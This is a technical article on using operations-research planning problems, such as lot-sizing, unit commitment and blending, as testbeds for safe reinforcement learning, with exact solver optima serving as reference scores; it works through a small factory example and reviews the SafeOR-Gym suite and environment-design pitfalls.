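# Operations-research problems as testbeds for safe reinforcement learning, with solver optima as reference values

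## Constrained learning, planning models and exact solvers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts to score higher on later attempts. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits the program must respect along the way, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum level of service. Operations research is an older field that deals with many of the same decisions. Its practitioners write a planning problem (which generators to run tonight, how much stock to order) as a set of equations and use software to compute the best plan. The same problem can therefore be used to test a learning program, with the planning software supplying the best possible score for comparison.

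A very small factory is enough to show both approaches. It makes one product over three periods, with demand for 20, 30 and 10 units in turn. The machine can make up to 40 units per period. Each period it runs costs 50, however much it makes, and each unit in storage at the end of a period costs 1. Storage starts empty, and the factory has to meet all demand on time. Fewer runs lower the running cost, but they mean making units early and paying to store them.

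### Reward and violation cost

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on, in practice nearly always a simulator. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the sum of the rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish, which takes three steps in the factory.

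A plan for the factory is three production figures fixed in advance, whereas a policy also specifies what to produce at stock levels the plan would never lead to. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's goal as finding the best mapping from states to decisions, not just the best sequence of decisions. The difference hardly matters in the factory because nothing there is random, so a deterministic policy that starts from the same empty store produces the same three figures every time.

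Safe reinforcement learning most often works with a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so earlier history adds nothing. "Constrained" means that the environment returns a second number at every step, the violation cost, which counts or measures broken constraints. Write $r_t$ for the reward and $c_t$ for the violation cost at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

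$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes when the agent follows $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost budget, the largest acceptable average violation cost per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the constraint being a sum over time, like the objective, so the mathematics for predicting future reward also works for predicting future violations. Many papers give later steps less weight, but in the factory problem, as in most planning models, every period counts in full.

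The word "cost" means different things in operations research and safe reinforcement learning. A violation cost measures constraint violations, not money. The factory's operating cost is the money it spends on running the machine and on storage, and the reward subtracts it.

As a CMDP, the factory has a state made of two numbers: the period $t$ and the stock $I_{t-1}$ left over from the period before. Demand $D_t$ needs no entry of its own, since the period determines it. The action is the quantity to make, $x_t$, anywhere from 0 to 40, so no policy can exceed the capacity. Customers who find the shelf empty go away for good (planners call these lost sales), and the violation cost counts the units they did not get:

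$$c_t = \max(0,\; D_t - I_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad I_t = \max(0,\; I_{t-1} + x_t - D_t),$$

$$r_t = -\big(50\,y_t + I_t\big), \qquad y_t = 1 \text{ if } x_t > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

The requirement to meet all demand becomes a budget of $d = 0$. Here is one possible episode, in which the agent makes 40 units, then none, then 10:

| Period | Demand | Stock at start | Production | Stock at end | Reward | Violation cost |
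|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 | −70 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

The total reward is −120 and the total violation cost is 10, so this policy breaks the budget. The two totals stay separate throughout training. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library of safe learning algorithms built on this separation. The environment passes reward and cost to the algorithm as two signals.

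### Penalties, budgets and hard constraints

A separate signal for violations lets the owner specify a level of service directly, rather than through a price per missed unit. The simpler alternative is to subtract a charge $\lambda$ from the reward for every unit of violation and train an ordinary agent on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, but the best policy then depends on $\lambda$. In the factory, if the charge is 1 per unmet unit, the best policy is to leave the machine off. Turning away all 60 units costs 60, while a single run costs 50 and leaves at least 20 units unserved, for a total of at least 70, and two runs cost 100 before any other charge. If the charge is 200, the best policy is to serve everyone, because running the machine in all three periods costs 150, which is less than the charge for one missed unit.

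A workable $\lambda$ is easy to find for a problem this small, but with neural networks the useful range can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced one of the standard constrained algorithms, tests fixed penalties on a simulated locomotion task called Ant-Circle. Policies trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 collected reward but committed very large violations, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 avoided violations but never learned to collect reward.

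Sometimes no penalty coefficient works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where the constraint only just holds. The penalised version instead minimises $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ with no constraint. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $\lambda$ above 1, it jumps to $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is 0 and $\cos x$ takes its worst possible value. The penalised objective is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval and never at $\pi/6$. Even where a good coefficient exists, finding it takes work. In an example that the paper reproduces, a search for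 the coefficient that would make a network 50% sparse took seven full training runs.

That example carries over to CMDPs only in part, because a policy may choose at random and mixing two policies gives intermediate trade-offs. In theory, the right coefficient therefore makes the constrained optimum one of the best policies for the penalised reward. But it makes other policies equally good, including some that exceed the budget and some that leave most of it unused. AlSaqabi (2026), in *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors*, met this problem with roadside radio units in Kuwait City, which save power by sleeping but may then answer a passing vehicle too late. The limit was that at most 1% of vehicles may wait longer than 100 milliseconds. Since 7% of the vehicles that meet a sleeping unit wait too long, at most 14.3% of traffic may arrive during hours when units sleep.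 Tuning a coefficient reached only the corner points of the trade-off between energy and lateness, so AlSaqabi added a repair step that pushed each schedule up to the limit. The repaired schedules used 39.5% less energy than units that never sleep.

There is a sound argument for using penalties when the budget is zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, explains that a penalty with a kink at the limit can reproduce the constrained problem with a finite coefficient, under some regularity conditions, whereas a smooth penalty, such as a squared violation, typically needs a coefficient that grows without bound. The factory's penalty per unmet unit has such a kink, which is why 200 is enough. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this kind, which penalise only violations, from their criticism. In training, however, large coefficients can make the learning signal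 noisier and the policy too cautious.

A CMDP's budget is also weaker than a ban because it limits only an average. Suppose $d = 10$ in the factory, and the policy makes either 20 units or none in the first period, with equal probability, and exactly what customers want afterwards. The average shortfall is 10 units, which is within budget, but half of all episodes fall short by 20. Wachi and colleagues list stricter forms, which require with probability one either that the total violation cost stays within the limit in every episode or that the cost stays below a threshold at every step. These usually increase safety but reduce reward. Bloor and colleagues, writing for chemical engineers, consider constraints that hold only on average typically insufficient for engineering systems.

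Papers do not always distinguish the two ideas. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of learning environments built from planning problems, describes the CMDP as requiring a policy to stay within safe outcomes at all times. The formula does not guarantee this for a general $d$. It does at $d = 0$, because a violation cost is never negative, so an average of zero rules out violations in any episode that has a chance of occurring. The budget still applies only to the finished policy, so violations can occur during training, though they do no harm in a simulator. According to Wachi and colleagues, most algorithms for the averaged form aim to reach the required safety once training has converged, and only encourage it before then.

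### The factory as a mixed-integer program

An operations researcher would write the factory down without any agent. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the company behind a leading solver, gives the usual linear form: minimise a weighted sum of the variables, subject to linear equations and to lower and upper bounds, with some variables restricted to integers. The restriction matters most for variables that can only be 0 or 1, because these express yes-or-no decisions. The factory has one in each period: the machine runs ($y_t = 1$) or it does not ($y_t = 0$). With production $x_t$, stock $I_t$ and demand $D_t$ as before, the program is

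$$\min \sum_{t=1}^{3} \big(50\,y_t + I_t\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad I_t = I_{t-1} + x_t - D_t, \quad 0 \le x_t \le 40\,y_t, \quad I_t \ge 0, \quad y_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad I_0 = 0,$$

for $t = 1, 2, 3$ and $(D_1, D_2, D_3) = (20, 30, 10)$. The first condition is bookkeeping: stock at the end equals stock at the start plus production minus demand. The second does two jobs. With the machine on, it caps production at 40, and with the machine off, it forces production to zero. The third, $I_t \ge 0$, is what obliges the factory to serve everyone, since any shortfall would push the stock below zero.

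This problem is called capacitated lot-sizing, and it derives from a model that Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin published in 1958. *Grid Theory and Polynomiality in Dynamic Lot-Sizing* (Mehiri, Absi and Suzanne, 2026) presents a more general version, with prices and capacities that change from period to period, a charge for each unit made, and a minimum size for each run. That version also requires that no stock remain at the end. The factory problem doesn't need this rule, because a leftover unit costs money and earns nothing, so the best plan leaves none. Mehiri and colleagues report that when capacity is the same in every period, as it is here, algorithms exist whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of periods. They also note that the problem is NP-hard with arbitrary capacities, which means that no known algorithm stays fast on every large instance.

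Planning models can also allow shortfalls. The lot-sizing model in *SDDmiP.jl* (2026), a paper on software for planning under uncertainty, has a separate variable for lost sales and adds a penalty for them to the objective, in the sense discussed above. The CMDP version of the factory keeps the variable but removes the penalty.

The mixed-integer program corresponds to the CMDP with a budget of zero, and a looser budget can only raise the best attainable reward. If a policy serves every customer in an episode, its three production figures form a valid plan for the program, and the plan's operating cost is the episode's reward with the sign reversed. Someone training agents can therefore use the program's optimum as a limit on how well any policy that serves every customer can do.

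One simple rule is to make in each period exactly what customers want in that period. That takes three runs and no storage, and costs 150. The plan is valid, but the rule doesn't show how much money it wastes. Judging that requires a lower bound on the cost of all plans. Customers want 60 units and a run yields at most 40, so every plan has at least two runs and costs at least 100. The best plan therefore costs between 100 and 150. A global solver such as Gurobi looks for cheaper plans and also raises the lower bound. It does this by branch and bound, a search that splits the problem into parts and discards those that cannot contain anything better. The relative difference between the cost of the best plan found so far and the bound is called the solver gap. Measured against the bound, it is 50% in this example. When the gap reaches zero, the plan is provably optimal. A heuristic produces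 only a plan, which may be optimal, but without a bound there is no way to know. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) gives an example of a power-network problem where the solver found the optimal plan after about 57 seconds but needed nearly 120 seconds to finish proving it optimal.

In practice, users often accept a small optimality gap, and *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025), a paper on scheduling power stations, notes that people still call the resulting plan optimal. This is harmless for a reference value as long as the gap is much smaller than the differences between the policies being tested.

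### The measurement problem

Suppose that a learning algorithm's curve has gone flat, and its policy for the factory serves every customer and earns −150. A second algorithm also ends at −150, and a third at −170. The best achievable score may be −150, or all three algorithms may share a weakness, such as a tendency to run the machine in every period, and the best score may be a good deal higher. The three scores would be the same in either case. Adding a fourth algorithm helps only if it does better than −150, because ranking the algorithms doesn't show how far the best of them is from the optimum.

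The same difficulty is worse for constraint violations. The policy in the table above left 10 units unserved, which may be because its training handled the constraint badly or because no policy could have met the budget. The second explanation is easy to rule out for the factory, since running the machine in every period meets all demand. But in an environment with dozens of interacting constraints, even the person who wrote the simulator may not know whether any policy can reach zero violations.

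Most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning are simulated robotics and control tasks with no proven best score for safe behaviour, so researchers can compare algorithms only with one another and with the budget. For the factory, the crude bound shows that no policy that serves everyone earns more than −100, so a policy that earns −150 falls short of the optimum by at most 50. A solver would give the exact gap. Ramanujam and colleagues call the solver's optimal reward the "ground truth" of an environment. Without it, researchers cannot tell from a low score alone whether the algorithm is weak or the task is hard.

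## Choosing a planning problem as a testbed

A useful testbed needs a model that a solver can read and solve, which provides the reference value, and decisions hard enough to reveal a weak learning algorithm. The factory is easy to solve exactly, but it would give a learning algorithm few chances to make mistakes. SafeOR-Gym, which Ramanujam and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, collects nine problems that meet both requirements.

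### What the problem needs

A solver works on equations rather than in a simulator, so the equations must include everything that affects the reward or the constraints. If the factory's simulator also forced the machine to rest for one period after each run, but the mixed-integer program left that rule out, the solver would return the best plan for a factory without that rule.

The constraints must also be equations or inequalities. The factory's condition $I_t \ge 0$ gives the solver a limit and the environment a measure of violation, whereas an instruction to "deliver reliably" gives neither. Writing each constraint separately also lets researchers count its violations separately. For unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to run and when, Ramanujam and colleagues plot violations of the minimum running time, the minimum rest time and the limits on changes in output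 separately, which shows which rules an algorithm fails to learn. If a solver finds a plan that satisfies every constraint, that plan proves that zero violations are possible.

Early decisions should restrict later ones, as they do in the factory through storage. Without storage, the best policy would be to produce just enough in each period to meet that period's demand, with no need to plan ahead.

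Most industrial plans also mix yes-or-no choices with quantities, which is awkward for a neural network because training adjusts its output a little at a time. In the factory, going from 39 units to 40 adds at most a small storage charge, but going from 0 to 1 adds 50. SafeOR-Gym's maintenance problem has the same kind of jump. The policy outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each compressor, and the environment rounds it to "run" or "service". Most small changes to that number have no effect, but one that flips the result to "service" takes the compressor out of use for days. Robot benchmarks in which every action is a continuous force don't test how well a policy handles such jumps.

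The instance has to be small enough for the solver to prove that its solution is optimal. Scheduling five generators over 24 hours involves 120 on/off decisions, or about $10^{36}$ combinations. Branch and bound can discard nearly all of them without checking each one, but it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly, and Ramanujam and colleagues note that real power systems can be too large to solve in the time available. Small instances also keep training times manageable. On a rented machine with one graphics processor, Ramanujam and colleagues report training times from about seven minutes to almost fourteen hours, depending on the environment and the algorithm.

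Trying the obvious rule of thumb before training anything is also worthwhile. Ramanujam and colleagues criticise older test problems, such as packing a knapsack, because a greedy rule comes close to the optimum without breaking a constraint. They say simple rules typically violate the constraints in their own, more realistic problems. Their inventory problem is an exception, since a textbook reordering rule gets within 3% of the optimum.

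### Why randomness comes later

When demand is fixed in advance, a solver can compute the single best total reward. Ramanujam and colleagues give this as their main argument for deterministic problems, since Gurobi can solve even the nonconvex ones to global optimality while strictly enforcing all the constraints. When demand is random, the solver's optimum for a known demand is an unfair target. If the factory's second-period demand were 20 or 40 with equal probability, a planner who knew the figure beforehand could do better than any policy that had to wait for it.

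Failures are also easier to interpret in a deterministic environment, because a missed delivery cannot be due to chance. This helps with the stated aim of SafeOR-Gym, which is to find out which structural features of a problem cause current algorithms to fail.

Fixed demand, however, removes much of the practical reason for wanting a learned policy. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might help with power-grid expansion because forecasts are uncertain and planners must keep revising them. If everything is known, a company can just run the solver. Still, an algorithm that cannot plan for known demand is unlikely to cope with unknown demand, so the deterministic version is an easy way to find weak algorithms early. Ramanujam and colleagues leave a broader treatment of uncertainty to future work.

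The suite includes a second, stochastic version of the maintenance problem, in which each compressor fails at its rated limit or one or two days earlier, with equal probability. In the written description of the inventory problem, customer demand is drawn from a normal distribution, but the paper reports a single optimal reward. Anyone who reuses this environment should check that demand is the same in every episode and matches the series given to the solver.

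### The nine problems in SafeOR-Gym

The table lists the instances that Ramanujam and colleagues tested. A bus is a connection point in a power grid.

| Problem | Tested instance | Episode length | Yes-or-no and whole-number choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-echelon inventory | 2 suppliers, 3 producers, 2 distributors, 1 retailer, 1 market, 11 supply routes | 30 days | None |
| Resource-task network | 3 raw materials, 2 intermediates, 2 products, 3 tasks, 3 pieces of equipment | 30 periods | Which tasks to start |
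| State-task network | Same network | 30 periods | Which tasks to start, and on which unit |
| Unit commitment | 5 generators, either on 1 bus or spread over 4 buses with 5 lines | 24 hours | Which generators to run |
| Grid storage | 3 buses, each with a generator and a battery | 24 hours | None |
| Generation and transmission expansion | 5 regions, 2 kinds of generator, 10 possible lines | 10 periods | How many generators and which lines to build |
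| Blending | 2 inputs, 2 products, 2 quality properties, 4 blenders | 6 periods | Which flows to open |
| Compressor maintenance | 3 compressors | 31 days | When to service each compressor |
| Air separation | 1 plant, 3 liquid products | 168 hours | Whether to run the plant |

In a multi-echelon inventory problem, goods pass through several tiers of a supply chain. The difficulty comes from lead times, the delays between placing an order and receiving it. Each route in the tested instance takes one day, so material that passes through every tier takes three days to get from a supplier to the retailer. A shortage on day 10 may result from a failure to order on day 7, and the learning algorithm has to connect the two. All order quantities are continuous, so the problem is good for testing whether an algorithm can handle delay before on/off choices are added.

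In process scheduling, a resource-task network describes a chemical plant as a set of tasks that turn some materials into others. Each task runs in batches with a minimum and a maximum size, so the agent may have to let material build up before starting one. Equipment is also a resource. A task takes up a reactor when it starts and releases it when it ends, so starting a batch now can block a more valuable one later. Revenue comes only from finished products, at the end of a chain of tasks, so a policy that never completes the chain gets little indication of the revenue it is missing.

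A state-task network adds the choice of which unit should perform each task, and units can differ in speed and capacity. The tested instance allows only one unit per task, to make the two environments comparable, so this choice never arises. The solver's optimum is also the same for both, so as tested they are nearly the same problem with different interfaces.

**Unit commitment.** Large generators wear out if operators switch them on and off too often, so each has a minimum up time and a minimum down time. If a generator with a minimum up time of eight hours starts at 6 a.m. to cover the morning peak, it has to run until 2 p.m. even if demand drops sharply at 10 a.m. Ramping limits restrict how fast its output can change. A unit producing 100 megawatts that can add 30 per hour must start increasing its output two hours before it has to supply 160. Because of both constraints, the policy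 must act ahead of demand, so the state includes a demand forecast. In the four-bus version, the policy must also respect the capacity of the lines between buses.

In the grid storage problem, batteries link the hours, since energy used at noon is not available in the evening. The three lines in the tested grid can carry 80, 90 and 120 megawatts, but the largest is switched off because of wildfire risk. Every hour, the policy chooses generator output, charging, discharging, deliberate cuts in supply, and the voltage angles that determine how power flows along the lines. Together, these choices must make the power entering each bus equal the power leaving it. The policy has to meet this equation exactly and cannot keep a safety margin, as it can learn to do with a limit.

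**Expansion planning** involves irreversible decisions about what to build. The number of generators must be an integer, each region has a maximum number of generators, and demand must be met in every period. A policy that builds too little early on fails to meet demand, and one that builds in the wrong region has to pay for extra transmission lines.

**Blending.** Refineries mix streams of different quality into products that must meet a specification. The amount of sulphur leaving a blender is the flow multiplied by the concentration, and both are unknown in advance, since the concentration depends on earlier mixing. Constraints with such products of two variables are called bilinear, and they are difficult because the average of two valid plans may be invalid. For example, 1 unit at 3% sulphur and 3 units at 1% each carry 0.03 units of sulphur, but the average plan, 2 units at 2%, carries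 0.04. When constraints are linear and quantities are continuous, the average of two valid plans is always valid, and solvers rely on this to compute good bounds quickly. A blender also cannot fill and empty in the same period. The problem has the shortest episodes in the suite, at six periods, but episode length is a poor guide to its difficulty.

An air separation plant, which uses a great deal of electricity to cool air and produce nitrogen, oxygen and argon, provides two planning problems. In the maintenance problem, each of the plant's three compressors has a maximum number of days it can run between services, a fixed service time, and a minimum wait before the next service. The policy has to stagger the services because the plant must buy any missing product from outside suppliers at an inflated price. In the production problem, the policy chooses output every hour, but customers collect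 only once a day. The policy can save money by producing when electricity is cheap, but a shortfall shows up only at the end of the day, up to 24 decisions after its cause. The policy also can't choose the amounts of the three products independently, because the problem restricts output to mixtures of operating points that the plant has used in the past.

Adding these difficulties one at a time makes it easier to find out why an algorithm fails. Inventory problems test how it handles delay without on/off decisions. Single-bus unit commitment then adds those decisions, and blending adds bilinear constraints. If an algorithm is tested only on the resource-task network, a failure could have any of several causes.

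### Robotics suites and older planning suites

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) has simulated robots that must avoid hazards, and it reports a measure of safety violations alongside the reward. *Safety Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to tasks with several agents and tasks with only visual input, and added a library of 16 algorithms. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar focus. It provides recorded data for training without a simulator and covers 38 popular tasks, from robot control to autonomous driving.

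These robotics suites lack a certified optimum, and adding one would be hard. A physics engine computes movement, including collisions and friction, in many small numerical steps. Writing a whole episode as equations would produce a very large nonconvex problem, and a solver would be very unlikely to prove a solution optimal.

*ORL* (Balaji et al., 2019) offered three early benchmarks from operations research, but all were online problems with random data, so a deterministic optimum would not have been a fair target. *OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez et al., 2020) used Gurobi to compute exact optima for deterministic knapsack problems and compared learned policies with them, so this use of solver optima predates SafeOR-Gym by at least five years. However, OR-Gym had no separate signal for constraint violations.

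Its bin-packing task shows why that matters. Every 20 minutes for a day, the agent assigns a new virtual machine to one of 50 physical computers. If it overloads one, it receives a large penalty and the episode ends. Hubbs and colleagues warn that the penalty has to be large enough, because otherwise the agent learns to end the episode as soon as it can. This is the problem of choosing a penalty coefficient again, and the final score also mixes wasted capacity with overloads. (They also offer a version that blocks overloading actions outright, which avoids the problem but no longer tests whether the agent can learn the constraint.)

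Ramanujam and colleagues compare their suite, SafeOR-Gym, with OR-Gym and SustainGym, a 2023 collection that includes electric-vehicle charging and data-centre scheduling. They say both older suites handle constraints by cutting values back to their limits or by subtracting penalties from the reward. SafeOR-Gym uses these methods too, but adds an explicit violation cost. It applies this cost only to breaches of safety-critical or physical limits, such as negative stock, and penalises lesser failures, such as late deliveries, through the reward.

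The comparison leaves out ORSuite, another library of operations-research environments. It lists SafeOR-Gym's observations as averaging 86 numbers, with a maximum of 4,280. The two figures can't both be right for nine environments, because a single observation of 4,280 numbers would bring the average above 470. The claim that SafeOR-Gym's instances are much harder is plausible, given the bilinear blending problem, but it is inferred from the structure of their constraints rather than measured.

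### Suites from 2025 and 2026

Newer suites have adopted the separate violation cost more readily than the certified optimum. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) present five power-system tasks as CMDPs, from electricity-market bidding to running a data centre's own small grid. They focus mainly on speed, and rewrote the grid calculations to run on a graphics processor together with the training. With this setup, 20 million steps of their unit-commitment task took under nine minutes. Slow simulators are an obstacle in this field. Pan, Liu and colleagues cite MARL2Grid-TR, a 2026 suite for operating transmission grids, whose baselines took roughly 120,000 processor hours to train and evaluate. *ORLoopBench* (2026) does keep a solver in the loop, but uses it to give feedback to language models that repair infeasible planning models.

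The unit-commitment task in PowerZooJax has 54 generators on a 118-bus network and a decision every half hour for a day. That makes 2,592 on/off decisions, over twenty times as many as in SafeOR-Gym's version. Pan and colleagues compare two learned policies with two simple rules:

| Method | Operating cost per day | Rate of line overloads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, no constraint handling | £1.58 million | 36% |
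| Learning with adaptive penalties | £3.50 million | 6% |
| Cheapest generators first, ignoring line limits | £2.89 million | not stated |
| All generators always on | £4.34 million | not stated |

The adaptive penalties clearly made the policy safer, and they also removed the shortfalls in reserve capacity that the standard policy had in 7% of cases. But they more than doubled the operating cost, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase was necessary. The cheapest plan without overloads might cost £3.4 million a day, which would make nearly all of the increase necessary, or £2 million, which would mean the safer policy wastes a great deal of money. The task specifies its ramping limits, minimum running times and power-flow equations, so a solver could in principle find the cheapest plan for any given day's demand, though proving that plan optimal would be harder on the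 larger instance.

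## Turning the planning model into a learning environment

A solver works on all three periods of the factory's mixed-integer program at once, whereas a learning agent goes through them one at a time. Whoever builds the environment must therefore divide the model into steps and decide what the agent observes, what its output means in tonnes or megawatts, and which mistakes count as violations. A small error in these choices can make violations unavoidable or let a policy earn more than the true optimum.

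### What the agent observes

The observation should contain everything that affects what happens next. In the factory, the period and the stock are enough, because goods are ready as soon as the machine makes them. If a batch took two periods, the agent would also need to know what was still in the machine, or it might make the same goods twice.

In the resource-task network of Ramanujam and colleagues, the observation starts with the stock of every resource, including equipment, which counts as 1 when free and 0 when in use. A table then lists what the running tasks will deliver and when. The rest is the demand for each product from the current period to the end of the episode, which makes 60 numbers for two products and 30 periods. This list gets shorter as periods pass, but a neural network needs a fixed number of inputs, so the environment adds zeros at the end to replace the past periods.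 The zeros are harmless because demand after the end of the episode doesn't affect the score.

The observation omits the prices of utilities such as steam and electricity, which may change from period to period. A network can still learn them if they follow the same pattern in every episode, because the number of zeros at the end indicates the period.

The multi-echelon inventory problem needs the stock at six sites, the goods in transit on eleven routes, current sales, the order backlog and the day. That comes to 20 numbers, plus one for each day of the demand forecast.

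Rules that depend on the past need some form of memory. In unit commitment, whether the agent may switch off a generator depends on how long it has been on, so the observation includes the generator's on/off status over recent hours. A generator with a minimum up time of eight hours needs at least nine such entries. The maintenance problem stores similar information more compactly, with one counter for the days since a compressor's last service and another for the days left in the current service.

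A short forecast window puts the policy at a disadvantage because the solver is given all demand from the start. The disadvantage shrinks with training if demand is the same in every episode, since a network whose inputs identify the current period can learn what demand comes next.

### From network output to physical quantity

Physical quantities have very different ranges: an order may run to hundreds of units and a voltage angle to a fraction of a radian. The policy network therefore gives every decision as a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and the environment converts it. For a task with a minimum batch $V^{\min}$ and a maximum batch $V^{\max}$, the batch size is

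$$x = V^{\min} + \frac{a+1}{2}\,\big(V^{\max} - V^{\min}\big).$$

An output of −1 gives the smallest batch, 0 the middle of the range and 1 the largest. If the smallest batch is above zero, no output value can leave the task idle. According to the description of the resource-task network, outputs within 0.001 of zero are set to exactly zero, but on this scale that gives a medium-sized batch.

Outputs that represent whole numbers have to be rounded, so in the expansion problem, outputs corresponding to 1.6 and 2.4 new generators both build two. The policy builds transmission lines indirectly, by choosing the power flow along each possible line. The first flow above a small threshold builds the line and incurs its full installation cost. This removes the need for ten yes-or-no outputs, but an untrained network's outputs are roughly random, so it will probably build most of the lines in the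 first period and can't undo it.

If the software clips the network's outputs to their range before they reach the inventory environment, the violation cost for orders above a route's capacity never applies, because the scaling allows such an order only if an output exceeds 1. Ji and colleagues describe wrappers in OmniSafe, layers of code between the algorithm and the environment, that can scale actions and clip them to their limits. Ramanujam and colleagues report orders above capacity during training, so the raw outputs apparently reached the environment in their runs.

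### One step of the resource-task network

Suppose a plant has two tasks, reaction and drying. The reaction turns 0.6 tonnes of material A and 0.4 tonnes of material B into one tonne of intermediate C. It uses the reactor, takes two periods and runs in batches of 20 to 100 tonnes. Drying turns C into the same weight of product P, uses the dryer and runs in batches of 10 to 50 tonnes. A and B come from earlier tasks, so the plant can't buy more of them. At the start of the period it has 30 tonnes of A, 40 of B, 25 of C and 15 of P. The reactor is free. The dryer is processing a 20-tonne batch that will finish at the end of the period. Customers want 25 tonnes of P now.

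The network outputs 0.5 for the reaction and −0.5 for drying. The environment first scales these to 80 and 20 tonnes. It then works out the largest batch that the materials allow, which for stocks $X_r$, minimum stocks $X_r^{\min}$ and a use of $|\nu_r|$ per tonne is

$$b = \min_r \frac{X_r - X_r^{\min}}{|\nu_r|} .$$

With minimum stocks of zero, the stock of A limits the reaction to 30/0.6 = 50 tonnes and the stock of B limits it to 40/0.4 = 100 tonnes, so the limit is 50 tonnes. If this limit were below the minimum batch of 20 tonnes, the environment would cancel the batch. Finally, the environment sets to zero any task whose equipment is busy.

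| | Reaction | Drying |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Scaled batch (tonnes) | 80 | 20 |
| Limit from materials | 50 | 25 |
| Equipment | Free | Busy |
| Batch that runs | 50 | 0 |
| Size of the correction | 30 | 20 |

The reaction uses up all 30 tonnes of A and 20 of B and occupies the reactor. The environment adds 50 tonnes of C, and the return of the reactor, to the pending outputs for two periods later. The plant sells its 15 tonnes of P, and the 20 tonnes from the dryer arrive too late for this period's demand, so P ends at 20. (The printed equations never subtract sold product from stock. A working simulator has to, or the plant could sell the same tonne every period.)

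The reward is revenue minus operating cost and minus a penalty of 1.5 times the price for each tonne of unmet demand. With a price of 10 and utilities at 0.4 per tonne of batch, the plant earns 150, loses 150 for the 10 missing tonnes and pays 20 for utilities, so the reward is −20. The violation cost is based on the corrections, which total 50 tonnes, so at an invented rate of 0.1 per tonne it is 5.

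Part of that violation cost is unavoidable. Even an output of −1 would have assigned 10 tonnes to the busy dryer and incurred a violation cost of 1. With a minimum batch above zero, the formulas as printed add a violation cost whenever a task's equipment is busy, even when the policy follows the best possible schedule. Either a separate on/off output for each task or a minimum batch of zero would fix this.

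The material limit also applies to each task separately. If a second task used C, and each task required 20 of the 25 tonnes in stock, both would pass the check. The stock would fall to −15, so the environment would reset it to zero and add 1 to the violation cost. Both batches would still run, and 15 tonnes of product would be made from material that was not in stock. The added cost would be the same for a shortage of 150 tonnes, because the environment counts only how many stocks leave their limits.

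### Late deliveries and impossible states

The OmniSafe documentation page *Safety Gymnasium Environment* specifies six values that the environment returns to the learning algorithm after each step: the observation, the reward, the violation cost, two flags for the end of an episode, and a record for extra information. That record is a good place to log each type of violation separately. When an episode ends, OmniSafe automatically resets the environment and returns the first observation of the next episode, so the true last observation is stored in the record. A researcher who checks final stocks has to read them there.

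SafeOR-Gym's environments are uneven in how they follow its rule of reserving the violation cost for unsafe or impossible states. They treat unmet demand as follows:

| Problem | Signal for unmet demand | Size of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-task and state-task networks | Reward | 1.5 times the product price per unit |
| Unit commitment | Reward | Fixed rate per unit of power |
| Grid storage | Reward | Fixed rate per unit of power |
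| Multi-echelon inventory | Reward | Fixed rate per unit of backlog |
| Generation and transmission expansion | Violation cost | Fixed charge plus the squared shortfall |
| Compressor maintenance | Violation cost | In proportion to the mismatch |
| Air separation | Violation cost | In proportion to the shortfall |

In unit commitment, a policy could leave the whole grid without power and incur no violation cost, as long as it shut the generators down within their limits. In the expansion problem, even a small shortfall in one region counts as a violation. "Zero violations" is therefore a much stronger result in some of these environments than in others.

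As a practical test, a failure belongs in the reward if the owner would accept it for enough money, and in the violation cost if not. A late pallet has a price, so it lowers the reward, while negative stock raises the violation cost because no payment makes it possible. Where unmet electricity demand belongs depends on whether the operator has customers who agree to be cut off for a fee. The solver's model must treat each failure the same way, with a penalty in the objective for one that lowers the reward and a hard constraint for one that raises the violation cost.

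The maintenance problem shows how easy it is to make a mistake here. According to its description, production and outside purchases both count towards demand, but the printed formula includes only production. Code that followed the formula would count every tonne the plant bought to meet demand during a compressor's service as a violation.

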